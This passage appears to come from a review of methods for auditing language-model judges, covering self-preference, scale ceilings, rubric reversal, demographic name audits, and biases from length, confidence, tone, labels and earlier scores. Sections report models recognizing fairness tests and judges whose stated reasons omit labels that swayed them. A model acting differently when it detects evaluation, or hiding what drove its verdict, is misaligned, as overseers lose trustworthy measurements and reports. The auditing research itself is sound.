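The result was 0.11 for Grok 4.5 and 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, about twice the gap between the top two models on the leaderboard. *CompanionBench* (2026), which tests AI companions, compared judges on the same conversations. It found that GPT-5.1 favored models from its own developer by 0.169 points in English and 0.263 in Chinese, even with its own answers excluded. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of judges for customer-service-style agents, Claude Opus 4.8 favored Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale.

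*GAUGE* calls its estimate "scale-invariant", which is too strong. The subtraction removes a judge's strictness if the judge takes the same amount off every mark, but it doesn't remove a difference in how widely judges spread their marks. Suppose a judge's own models are one unit of quality better than the rest, and no judge favors any model. If the judge scores that unit as a full point, and its peers, which use less of the scale, score it as half a point, the formula still gives a self-preference of 0.5.

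Ranks avoid this problem because they don't depend on spread. In *K-Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked a sibling model second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth, so at least some of GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for its developer's models seems real. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses ranks as its main measure for the same reason. On average, its eight judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than other judges did.

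But ranks have a ceiling too, since no answer can rise above first place. Claude Opus wrote the best answers in that study and ranked its own only 0.97 positions higher, the fourth-largest effect of the eight. The study cites this as evidence that self-preference does not depend on answer quality. But Opus also had the least room to raise its answers, so the result may understate its preference.

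A judge that barely varies its marks has the opposite problem, because its measured self-preference will be close to zero whatever it prefers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had two such judges among its ten, and warns that a pooled estimate treats their near-zero gaps as evidence about self-preference.

### Which checks and models help?

The first check is to count the marks at each end of the scale, in each group, before and after the edit. If hardly any marks are at either end, a ceiling or floor effect can't explain much.

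The auditor can then see whether the effect persists away from the ends of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies how a previous score influences a judge's own, found that marks tended to fall, and that the scale's ceiling was not the whole explanation. An answer that already has a 5 can only go down, and the falls did shrink by about 0.21 points for each point of distance from the top. But answers away from the ceiling still fell by 0.227 points on average (confidence interval 0.098 to 0.343).

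A Tobit model treats a top mark as "5 or more" and estimates what the effect would be without the limit. *The As-If Machine* (2026) applied one to human survey answers. For an item on which fewer than 1% of people chose the maximum, the estimated effect barely changed, from 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. In a second study, the treatment raised the share of people choosing the maximum by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. The correction depends on an assumption about the shape of the distribution above the limit, usually that it is normal, and nobody can check this from marks that stop at 5.

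An auditor can also report how the edit changes the probability of each mark, rather than treating marks as quantities. *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020) develops this approach for opinion surveys. It also points out that reducing the marks to "4 or higher" and "below 4" loses information, since a five-point scale can be split in four places and each split gives a different effect. *Difference-in-differences with ordinal data* (Hole and Ratcliffe, 2025) offers an easier estimator of the same kind, and *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios* (Lee and Lee, 2025) recommends logit models for categories.

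No model is neutral, though, because which group the grader favored depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose an edit raises the pass rate from 50% to 60% in one group and from 90% to 95% in another. The first group gained more in percentage points (10 versus 5), but the second gained more in log-odds (0.75 versus 0.41).

An auditor should calculate a difference-in-differences in more than one unit. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) did so for gains in accuracy on benchmark data and real data. The benchmark gain was larger by 35.59 percentage points, by 1.676 in log-odds, and by 0.328 as a share of the remaining errors. It was larger in all eight training runs on every scale, so the choice of unit did not create the difference. The size of the difference was less certain, because the share of the benchmark gain that failed to carry over to real data ranged from 60% to 80%.

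Better still, auditors can avoid the problem by designing the audit to compare groups that start with the same distribution of marks. They do this automatically when they put different names on identical applications.

### Two features at once

An interaction is a difference-in-differences between features: the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Suppose that length adds 0.4 points and confidence adds 0.3, and that neither affects the other. A short, cautious answer worth 4.5 would then receive these marks:

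| | Cautious | Confident |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Long | 4.9 | 5.0 (5.2 without the ceiling) |

The estimated interaction is 5.0 − 4.9 − 4.8 + 4.5 = −0.2. Confidence seems to raise the score less in long answers, but only because the scale stops at 5.

A more basic mistake is to report an interaction whenever two features together have a larger effect than either alone. Two independent effects in the same direction always meet that test. *LLM GerryMandering* shows that independent effects on different outcomes can meet it too. If a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression, a Muslim woman is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the reference group, which is farther than either identity alone, even though the two effects don't interact.

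The study measured how often this goes wrong on 150 synthetic datasets, each with 738 pairs of identities and no interactions. With the usual significance test, the rule flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset. An additive method, which fits a separate effect for each identity and flags only the pairs that depart from the sum of those effects, flagged an average of 0.09. When the researchers added real interactions, the additive method found 84% of them, while the rule found 32% even with a better significance test.

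Those figures are for continuous answers. When the researchers rounded the answers to whole numbers, the additive method raised a false alarm in 20% of datasets, and every published alternative they tried did so in at least 73%. Rounding creates interactions in much the same way as a ceiling does. Adding 0.3 points to a 3.4 raises the rounded score from 3 to 4, but adding 0.3 to a 3.0 leaves it at 3.

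Thirteen open models answered questionnaires about invented Indian people. The additive method flagged 3.0% of the pairs and the older rule flagged 7.1%, with few pairs flagged by both. In every model, the largest interaction was between gender identity and sexual orientation. The models were attributing traits to people rather than grading answers, but the same arithmetic applies to an audit of length and confidence.

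### Reversing the numbers

The scale can affect marks even when none are near its limits, because a judge may associate a number with a level of quality whatever the rubric says. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* by keeping the criteria but making 1 the best mark instead of 5. They subtracted each reversed mark from 6 to make it comparable with the normal marks. A judge who gave 4 under the normal rubric should have given 2 under the reversed one, which converts back to 4.

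The researchers also ran the normal rubric twice because judges are not perfectly consistent. Their measure is the agreement between the two normal runs minus the agreement between a normal run and a reversed one.

They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. Agreement fell after reversal in 34 of the 35 combinations, and in 25 the drop was statistically clear and above their threshold of 2 percentage points. On a set of news summaries, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 had similar agreement after reversal, at 81% and 82%. But in the repeated run, Gemma had agreed with itself 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86%, so reversal lowered Gemma's agreement by about 17 points and GPT-5.4's by about 4. Larger models were not necessarily steadier, since the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had bigger drops than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

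A judge that makes mistakes on a reversed scale may still mark correctly on the normal one. "1 = excellent" is an unusual rule, and the judge may be reverting to the usual one. The measure also doesn't record the direction of changes in marks, so it can't show whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient.

For an audit, such slips would shrink the measured effect. Suppose an edit is worth τ points, and under the reversed rubric the judge forgets the reversal on a share w of answers, for both versions of each. Those answers show an effect of −τ, so the average is

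(1 − w)τ − wτ = (1 − 2w)τ

With τ = 0.5 and w = 0.2, the audit finds an effect of 0.3. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the marks from both directions, so that the result depends less on an arbitrary choice of direction. In this example, the average would be 0.4, which is worse than using the normal scale alone. Averaging is reasonable when nobody knows which direction the judge handles better, and it requires one more call per answer.

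### Rating, deciding and ranking the same applications

The question format could matter more than the numbers on the rating scale. Martin Lukk's 2026 study of charitable aid reported that the same models favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalized some of them when they ranked requests side by side. If such reversals were common, an auditor could find bias for or against a group by choosing the format.

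Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). For each domain, they paired each of 12 applications with 40 names chosen to suggest a race and gender. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed.

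Some sets contained one application under four names. In others, which Vohra and Ravikiran call disguised, the four applications differed in quality. The names rotated across these sets so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each place in the list. A disguised set looks like ordinary grading work, but over many sets the differences in quality average out across races.

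The reversal did not appear. In the main test, the effect of Black-sounding names on hiring ratings differed from their effect on hiring rankings by 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. That interval is wide enough to include a reversal of the size Lukk reported. None of the 36 planned comparisons (three domains, three formats, and four groups defined by race or gender) was significant after correction for multiple tests.

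The null result for ratings does not rule out a small effect. Black-sounding names raised hiring ratings by 0.047 points, about half of Lukk's 0.090, and the uncorrected interval just excluded zero. The equivalence test ruled out effects above 0.084, barely below the published figure. For rankings, the extra data described in the previous section excluded a penalty of the published size only for hiring. The analysis could not distinguish planted disparities of 0.05 or 0.10 rank positions from zero, and the published ranking effect of 0.067 lies between them.

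They also reran Lukk's own materials on the five models. Both effects went in the same direction as in the original, though neither was significant. The reversal may therefore depend on something in those materials, but the evidence is weak.

The sets with identical applications gave no information about race. The models tied all of them, as well as every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or neighborhood. Forbidding ties would not have helped, because a model would have to rank four identical applications by something arbitrary, such as the order in which they were listed. Vohra and Ravikiran note that Lukk's audit forbade ties, which may have caused some of the original reversal.

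### Effects of the audit itself

Order did affect the disguised rankings. The first application in the list gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The paper's title says such effects "rival" demographic bias, which is fair, but the data do not show that they are larger, since the interval for the difference includes zero.

A judge's preference for one position creates a false effect when answer order is correlated with the target feature. Suppose a judge unaffected by tone picks the first answer 60% of the time, and the auditor puts the confident version first in 75% of comparisons. The confident version will win 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 55% of the time. Showing every pair in both orders removes this false preference. The rotation in the disguised sets did the same for race.

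Vohra and Ravikiran also found an error of this kind in their own work. To check whether wording mattered, they repeated some of the hiring ratings with two paraphrased instructions. Applicants with Black-sounding names now seemed to do much worse, averaging 3.01 under the first paraphrase against 3.43 for those with White-sounding names. But a numerical pattern in the rule that assigned names to this smaller set of applications kept giving the same names to the same applications. The gap had already been there under the original instructions, when the applications with Black-sounding names averaged 2.96 and those with White-sounding names 3.39.

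In a comparison of ratings of the same applications, the effect of the wording on the racial gap was −0.01 points for one paraphrase and −0.02 for the other. A new run with names evenly assigned confirmed this. The main experiment was balanced because it put every name on every application, but a subset of a balanced experiment can be unbalanced. A table of the average starting mark in each group would show such an imbalance.

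### Do models recognize the audit?

A model might behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests and asked what the request was for. They asked once with a list of five possible purposes, one of which was a test of fairness or bias, and once as an open question. This is how often the models identified a fairness or bias test:

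| Applications in the set | List of options | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, names suggest different races | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, different hobbies or neighborhoods | 100% | 89% |
| Different quality, names suggest different races | 70% | 2% |
| Different quality, no demographic contrast | 74% | 5% |

The models clearly recognize the transparent design, but whether they recognize the disguised one depends almost entirely on how the question is asked. Given a list of options, they picked the fairness test 70% of the time for disguised sets and 74% of the time for sets that contained no demographic contrast and so could not have been tests of racial bias. They seem to have picked it because it was listed. The open question is also imperfect, because the replies were scored by a keyword rule that nobody had independently checked, and a model may notice something without mentioning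 it.

In both versions, the question came after the ranking, so neither shows what a model recognized while ranking. They also don't show that recognition changed a verdict. The models recognized the sets with different hobbies as often as those with different races, and tied both every time, so identical content is enough to explain the ties. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran two models with reasoning switched on, the racial contrast in ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, while recognition hardly changed.

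### From one format to another

If a grader's marks always rise with its underlying assessment of an answer, changing the rating scale can change the size of a consistent effect but not reverse its direction. An edit that improves the assessment of every answer can't lower the marks on any scale. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), changing one element of the scale, such as its range, moved language models' scores by about 0.10 after conversion to a common scale and put about 20% of texts in a different category.

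Even the direction of the effect can depend on the scale if the edit helps some answers and hurts others. Suppose half the answers rise from 1 to 3 and the other half fall from 5 to 4. The average mark goes up by half a point, but if only a 5 counts as a pass, the pass rate drops from 50% to zero. A pass-or-fail verdict can also stay the same when the grader's opinion changes, so finding no effect on verdicts is only weak evidence that the edit has no effect on marks.

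Moving from ratings to comparisons also assumes that the judge evaluates an answer the same way when a rival is beside it. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* gives reason to doubt this. It found that the influence of cues unrelated to an edited image's quality depended on whether the judge scored one image or chose between two. A claim that most people preferred an image raised its win rate with every judge, whereas a watermark or a change in color saturation had little effect on choices.

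It is safest to audit the grader in the format it will use, including how it returns its answer. Vohra and Ravikiran had the models submit some decisions through software function calls instead of text, and concluded that this changed nothing. For hiring decisions, the gap between Black-sounding and White-sounding names was −0.2 percentage points in text and 1.5 points through function calls. Neither gap differed significantly from zero, but the confidence interval for function calls ran from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so that result alone could not rule out a gap of 4 points.

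## What have audits found about length, confidence and framing?

Audits have found large framing effects from emotional tone and from labels that give an answer's author or date. Some judges also give lower marks when shown a low score from an earlier round. The effect of length depends on whether the change pads an answer, adds detail or cuts it short. Confidence is the least well measured of the three features. Most of these audits had no paraphrase baseline, so rewording alone may have caused some of the flips they reported.

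### Padding, detail and truncation

Judges differ in whether they prefer padded answers. *Judging the Judges* tested them on the same 50 expansion pairs, in which the longer version of an answer was meant to add no facts. Each judge could pick either version or call a tie. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it picked the longer version minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12.

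With just 50 pairs, only the first two results are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.40 means that it picked the longer version 20 more times than the shorter one, which is significant under McNemar's test regardless of ties. Claude picked the shorter version only six more times than the longer one. That difference could be chance if Claude picked a winner in ten or more pairs, so it is weak evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers.

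The paper originally concluded that all five judges preferred the shorter version. That analysis counted verdicts by position, as if the longer answer always came in the same place, when it came first in 34 pairs and second in 16. The revised paper corrects the scores, but one summary line still gives the old conclusion.

The judges agreed much more about truncation. Each of the five chose the full answer over its truncated version in at least 88% of the 25 pairs. GPT-4o and Claude therefore favored complete answers, even though they showed no clear preference for padded ones.

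*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports a larger test of padding. It applied the CALM tests of Ye and colleagues to seven LLM judges, five of them from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The original length test padded only the worse answer in each pair, so it could not detect a bias against padding. Lukassen and colleagues also padded the better answer. They sent each unedited prompt twice and calculated the "excess", which is the share of verdicts that changed after the edit minus the share that changed on repetition.

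Across 500 pairs, padding the worse answer changed almost none of the 2026 judges' verdicts, with an excess of 0 to 3 per 100. Padding the better answer produced an excess of 10 to 19 per 100. The smallest of these effects, for Qwen3.8-27B, had a 95% interval of 7 to 13, so padding clearly made all five judges less likely to choose the better answer. The median judge chose the better answer 97% of the time without padding and 85% of the time when that answer was padded. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a judge from the original study, chose the better answer more often when it was padded, rising from 86% to 95%.

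Some of the new judges' switches may be justified. The two answers in each of these pairs are equally correct but differ in clarity, and padding the clearer one with redundant phrases makes it less clear. Nobody checked which answer was better after the edit.

### Longer code

Judges of computer code respond to length too. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 correct and 200 incorrect programs in each of five programming languages and asked judges whether each program did its task. In one test, they replaced every variable name with 24 random letters, which does not change what a program does. GPT-4o then passed more of the incorrect programs, by 7.7 percentage points in Python, 7.5 in Java, 5.6 in C++ and 2.1 in JavaScript. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the increase in Python was 11.7 points.

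Moon and colleagues averaged three runs for these judges but gave no intervals. The Python result for GPT-4o would be significant by McNemar's test unless at least 31% of the verdicts had flipped, while the JavaScript result could easily be due to chance. Random letters also remove a name's meaning, so this experiment alone cannot show that length caused the effect. However, Moon and colleagues report that the effect began with two-character names and grew with name length, which suggests that length matters.

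They also lengthened programs by adding an unused function, which increased the average length of the Python programs by about 64%. GPT-4o became stricter, and its pass rate fell by 7.0 percentage points for correct programs and 4.1 points for incorrect ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash became more lenient, and its pass rate rose by 1.9 points for correct programs and 6.7 points for incorrect ones. The same judge can therefore become stricter or more lenient depending on how the same code is lengthened.

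### The 36.6% reversal rate

*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, introduces HUB-J, a method that produced a much larger figure for length. HUB-J looks for features that might explain why a judge disagrees with people. It then edits answers in cases where the judge and people agreed, to measure how strongly each feature affects the verdict. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, GPT-4o reversed its choice in 36.6% of tests when an answer's length changed, and in 39.4% when the answer was turned into a comprehensive list.

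The article doesn't report the number of pairs, an uncertainty interval or the direction of the flips for either test, so the 36.6% flip rate is not evidence that GPT-4o prefers longer answers. The rate may also include verdicts that would have changed anyway. This is more likely because the test started from cases where the judge agreed with people. A judge sometimes agrees by luck on a close call, and even a harmless edit may change such a verdict.

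The other features provide a rough check on whether rewriting itself causes the reversals. On average across judges, list format reversed 28.6% of choices, a focus on implementation 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. If rewriting an answer in any style reversed many choices, all five rates should be high. The lowest is about 8%, which suggests that rewriting in general explains only a minority of the reversals for lists. This assumes that the rewrites changed similar amounts of text, and that a general reaction to rewording did not cancel the effect of a particular style.

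### Why the direction differs

GPT-4o took part in all four of these audits, although not necessarily in the same version. Its results show how much depends on the edit:

| Change in length | Test size | Result for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Expansion meant to add no facts | 50 pairs | 4 points toward the shorter version |
| Redundant phrases in the better answer | 500 pairs | 4 points away from the padded answer |
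| Redundant phrases in the worse answer | 500 pairs | 2 points toward the padded answer |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 200 incorrect programs per language | 2 to 8 points more programs passed |
| Unused function | 200 incorrect programs per language | 4 points fewer to 5 points more programs passed |
| Length altered by HUB-J | Not reported | 36.6% of choices reversed, in an unreported direction |

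A simple model shows how one judge could produce results in both directions:

change in score = effect of the extra words + value of new content − cost of repetition

Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points for 100 extra words and 0.5 points for each new fact, but subtracts 0.4 points for repetition. Padding an answer with 100 redundant words lowers its score by 0.2 points. Adding 100 words that contain one new fact raises it by 0.7, and cutting 100 words and two facts lowers it by 1.2. An auditor who used only padding would conclude that the judge penalizes length, while one who used added detail or truncation would conclude that it rewards length, even though both measured the score changes correctly.

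None of these audits isolates the effect of length, because padding adds repetition and expansion may add facts. Added facts are also a problem for RATE, a method that rewrites responses twice and found smaller length effects in reward models than simple comparisons did. The practical course is to report the kind of lengthening, such as padding or expansion, along with its effect.

Some graders also prefer formatted answers. *Judging the Judges* compared answers in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type, with the same content in plain prose. On the same kind of score, the preference for markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and only 0.10 for GPT-4o. The paper averaged over both orders, so a preference for one position cannot explain these scores. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose markdown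 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and between 73% and 97% for the other four judges.

GPT-4o was nearly indifferent to markdown, which seems to conflict with the 39.4% of choices it reversed after answers were turned into comprehensive lists. One possible explanation is that turning an answer into a comprehensive list also adds points the original lacked, which would improve its content. Reactions to rewording could also explain part of the difference, since only the 39.4% figure counts changes in both directions.

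### When length predicts a difference but editing does not change it

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* directly compares correlation with intervention. It studies what happens when a research group replaces a judge with a newer version, in one case moving from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4. Both versions scored the same machine-learning research proposals, and the difference between their scores varied considerably across proposals. Features of the proposals, such as their year, field, length and ratings from human reviewers, explained 46% of that variation. Length was the strongest predictor the paper reports: the longer the proposal, the higher the newer judge tended to score it relative to the older one.

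The researchers then took the 24 proposals whose score differences were furthest from the average and made two edited versions of each. In one, a language model compressed the text while keeping every technical claim and number. The researchers asked for about 60% of the original length, but the median was 69%. In the other, the model removed hedging and rhetorical emphasis without changing the length. Both judges scored the originals and the edited versions three times, which took 432 calls.

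Neither edit had a detectable effect. Compression changed the gap between the judges by 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.15 to 0.21), and the change of style changed it by 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.15). Noise is an unlikely explanation, because the gaps on the unedited proposals had a correlation of 0.93 with the earlier ones. A natural reading is that longer proposals tend to contain something besides length that raises the newer judge's scores, and that compression didn't remove it.

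The test rules out a large difference in how the two judges respond to length, at least for these 24 proposals and this amount of compression. It does not show that either judge ignores length, because it measures only the gap between their scores. If both judges gave an extra half-point for length, compression would lower both scores by half a point and leave the gap unchanged.

The paper also calls style a strong predictor of the gap, but the features it lists for the regression include no measure of style. The evidence for a correlation that disappeared after editing is therefore stronger for length than for style.

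### Confidence

The best-known test of hedging is EMBER, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2024. It adds phrases such as "I'm sure" or "I'm not certain" to answers without changing whether they are correct. Judges including GPT-4o tended to mark down answers with either kind of phrase, and they penalized uncertainty more. This is worrying for developers who want models to admit doubt, but the judges tested are now old.

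The newer evidence is mostly indirect. In one test, Moon and colleagues added a crude form of confidence to programs, a comment at the top that reads "correct code". The comment raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 37% to 49% for incorrect Python programs and from 85% to 92% for correct ones. It raised the pass rates of both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for correct and incorrect programs in C++, Python, Java and JavaScript.

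A 12-point effect on 200 programs is too large to be chance unless more than three-quarters of the verdicts flipped. The audit had no neutral comment as a baseline, but results with other comments suggest that the content mattered. A comment that described the author as a beginner lowered GPT-4o's pass rate by 4 to 8 points for both correct and incorrect programs in all four languages. If the judge had reacted only to the presence of a comment, both comments should have moved its verdicts in the same direction.

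Adding a claim of correctness to a program is rather different from removing uses of "perhaps" from an essay. The version of the proposals without hedging, described above, comes closer to a test of ordinary confidence, but it again measured only the gap between two judges. It also removed rhetorical emphasis along with the hedging. Removing hedging should make a text more confident, while removing emphasis should make it less so, and the two effects could cancel if a judge responds to both.

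*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes assertiveness among the 12 biases in its benchmark. It concludes that most judges, including strong ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, are severely biased in many of the tests. That conclusion covers all 12 biases together, so it gives little idea of the effect of assertiveness alone. A clean test of how confident wording affects current judges would add and remove hedges separately, keep the length and facts fixed, and compare the effect with that of a paraphrase.

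### Labels for source, date and education

Other audits change only what the judge is told about the answers. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave each of two answers a label, asked a judge to choose between them, then swapped the labels and asked again. They tested six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, on 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5 and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark.

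Marioriyad and colleagues describe their measure as the share of verdicts that change, but their tables report a net shift. This is the percentage of pairs in which the judge picks the first answer under one assignment of labels, minus the percentage under the other. Swapping changes both labels at once, so the effect may be larger than that of labeling only one answer.

For the stories, labeling one as written in 2025 and the other in 1950 shifted verdicts toward the newer one by 9 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku, with the other four judges in between. Labeling the authors as educated and uneducated shifted verdicts by 8 points for GPT-4o and 74 points for Qwen3-235B. Stories labeled as written by a human gained between 7 and 45 points over those labeled as written by a language model. For the explanations, GPT-4o favored answers labeled as newer by 30 points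 and those labeled as human by 6. With GPT-4o, an expert label gained 18 points over an unknown source, and a human label gained 7.

The study reports no confidence intervals, but McNemar's test helps separate real shifts from chance. With 100 pairs, a net shift of 20 points or more is significant even if every verdict flipped. A shift of 6 points could be chance if ten or more verdicts flipped. The largest effects of date and education are therefore certainly real, while GPT-4o's preference for human explanations is doubtful.

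There was no baseline for the effect of swapping labels in general, but the gender and ethnicity labels can serve as one. Labeling authors as male or female shifted verdicts by at most 6 points, and labeling them as Black or White by at most 8, in no consistent direction. Swapping one label for another is therefore not enough by itself to produce shifts of 30 or 70 points. These results do not prove that judges are free of racial or gender bias, since a judge may show less bias in response to an explicit label than to a name or dialect.

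Claims of authority had similar but smaller effects in the code audit. Calling a program's author an expert raised GPT-4o's pass rate by at most about 4 points in any of the four languages, while calling the author a beginner usually lowered it by more.

### Do judges admit to using a label?

Marioriyad and colleagues also asked for a short reason with each verdict and counted how often the reasons mentioned the label. On the stories, Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points toward the newer story and never mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B shifted by 74 points toward educated authors and mentioned education in 13% of its reasons. Reasons mentioned the label more often for the explanations, where Qwen3-235B mentioned education 76% of the time and the date 57% of the time.

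A label can appear in a judge's reasons without having changed the verdict. Ethnicity came up in 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons for the explanations, but the ethnicity labels shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. An auditor who searched the reasons for suspicious words would have flagged ethnicity in this judge and missed the date in Claude 3 Haiku.

The prompt asked for the chosen answer before the reason, which may have made the reasons less informative, because the judge could write its reason to defend a choice it had already made. The results may not apply to judges that reason before they decide. In an example from Lukassen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 compares two answers and notes the claim that 90% of people prefer one of them. It writes that popularity is not a measure of accuracy and picks the other answer.

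That reply shows that a newer judge can notice a cue and resist it in a particular case. But similar claims still changed about 6 in every 100 of this judge's verdicts (interval 4 to 9), beyond the changes that came from simply repeating the grading.

### An earlier score

Judges in automated systems often see an answer's history, for example when a program requests revisions until the answer passes and keeps a record of earlier attempts in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested whether this history affects the score. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 was a pass. They saw each text with no history, with a note that it was a revision, or with that note plus an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

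The average effects of the full record, compared with no history, varied greatly between judges:

| Judge | Change in mark | 95% interval | Change in pass rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −1.14 to −0.25 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.46 to −0.36 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −0.33 to −0.22 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.21 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −0.32 to −0.15 | −8.9 |
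| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −0.13 to 0.00 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | −0.05 to 0.00 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.04 | +4.2 |

The researchers attempted 192,000 evaluations of only 20 texts, with every judge grading each text 100 times under each condition at each of four temperatures. The paper rightly calculates its intervals by resampling the texts, which is why the interval for Claude is almost a full point wide despite thousands of grades. The effect varied by task, averaging −0.34 for factual questions and only −0.05 for code review.

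The title attributes the effect to anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates too close to a number they have just seen. If judges worked this way, an earlier score of 1 should lower the mark much more than an earlier score of 3.9. In an analysis of the probabilities of each mark, mainly in GPT-4.1, adding the record made a clear difference, while changing the score in it made comparatively little. GPT-4.1 may be responding more to being told that the answer failed last time than to the specific score.

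The full record added an attempt number as well as a score, so the extra effect beyond the revision note can't be attributed to the score alone. Every earlier score was also below the pass mark, so the data don't show whether a high earlier score would raise the grader's mark. They also don't show whether an equally long record of irrelevant details would lower it.

The researchers also tested a system that sorts industry data into categories, using correct labels supplied by people. Showing the judge a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made and changed 10.2% of its correct judgments to the wrong label. This is better evidence that an earlier judgment biases the judge toward the same answer, because the cue named a particular answer and the errors moved toward it.

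### Which effects persist in current judges?

Lukassen and colleagues' comparison shows that some of the effects in the original CALM tests have nearly disappeared, while others have grown or changed direction. The table gives the excess, the number of verdicts per 100 that changed beyond those that changed on repetition:

| Edit | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
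| Emotional tone, on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 |
| Invented citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 |
| Invented citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Name of a famous model on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 |
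| Order of the answers swapped | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 |
| Neutral note that an assistant is a software engineer | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 |

The researchers call an effect a bias only if its whole 95% interval is above 5. By that rule, none of the 2026 judges is biased by order, claimed majorities or famous names. Notes that identified an assistant as female, Black, a refugee or a member of one of three other groups changed about as few verdicts as the neutral note did.

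Of the biases found in earlier judges, sensitivity to tone has most clearly persisted. Rewriting the better answer in a sad tone left only 25% of the median 2026 judge's verdicts unchanged, about the same as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original CALM tests. Across all four tones, the median judge chose the better answer 97% of the time before the edit and 30% after it. Applying the same tones to the worse answer changed almost no verdicts.

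The audit had no paraphrase baseline for tone, but general rewording cannot plausibly explain a fall of 67 points. The same language model also wrote the padded versions, and the better answer was chosen only 12 points less often when it was padded.

It is less certain that tone alone caused the fall. An angry version of a mathematics answer opens with a rude question about having to "spell it out for you", which adds nothing to the explanation. The two answers in these pairs differ mainly in clarity, so a rewrite that makes the better one less clear could remove its advantage. Differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in which of the LLM judges' verdicts flipped, with some rewrites flipping almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. This could be because certain rewrites damaged the answer, or because some tones are more off-putting than others.

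GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with an invented citation, but GPT-4o and all five newer judges penalized them. The median 2026 judge's accuracy rose from 67% to 89% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 31% when it was on the better one. A test that put citations only on worse answers would have made this penalty look like better judgment. The newer judges may be right to penalize these citations, because they are fake and some are implausible. A test with real sources would show whether the judges penalize all citations or only bad ones.

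A bias that has almost disappeared can return when developers turn a model into a cheaper judge. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option and write no text. A claim of majority support for an answer changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance in Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 and 27 in two decision models built on it. The order of the answers also biased all eight decision models. The study could not determine whether the extra training, the format of the request or the lack of a written explanation was responsible.

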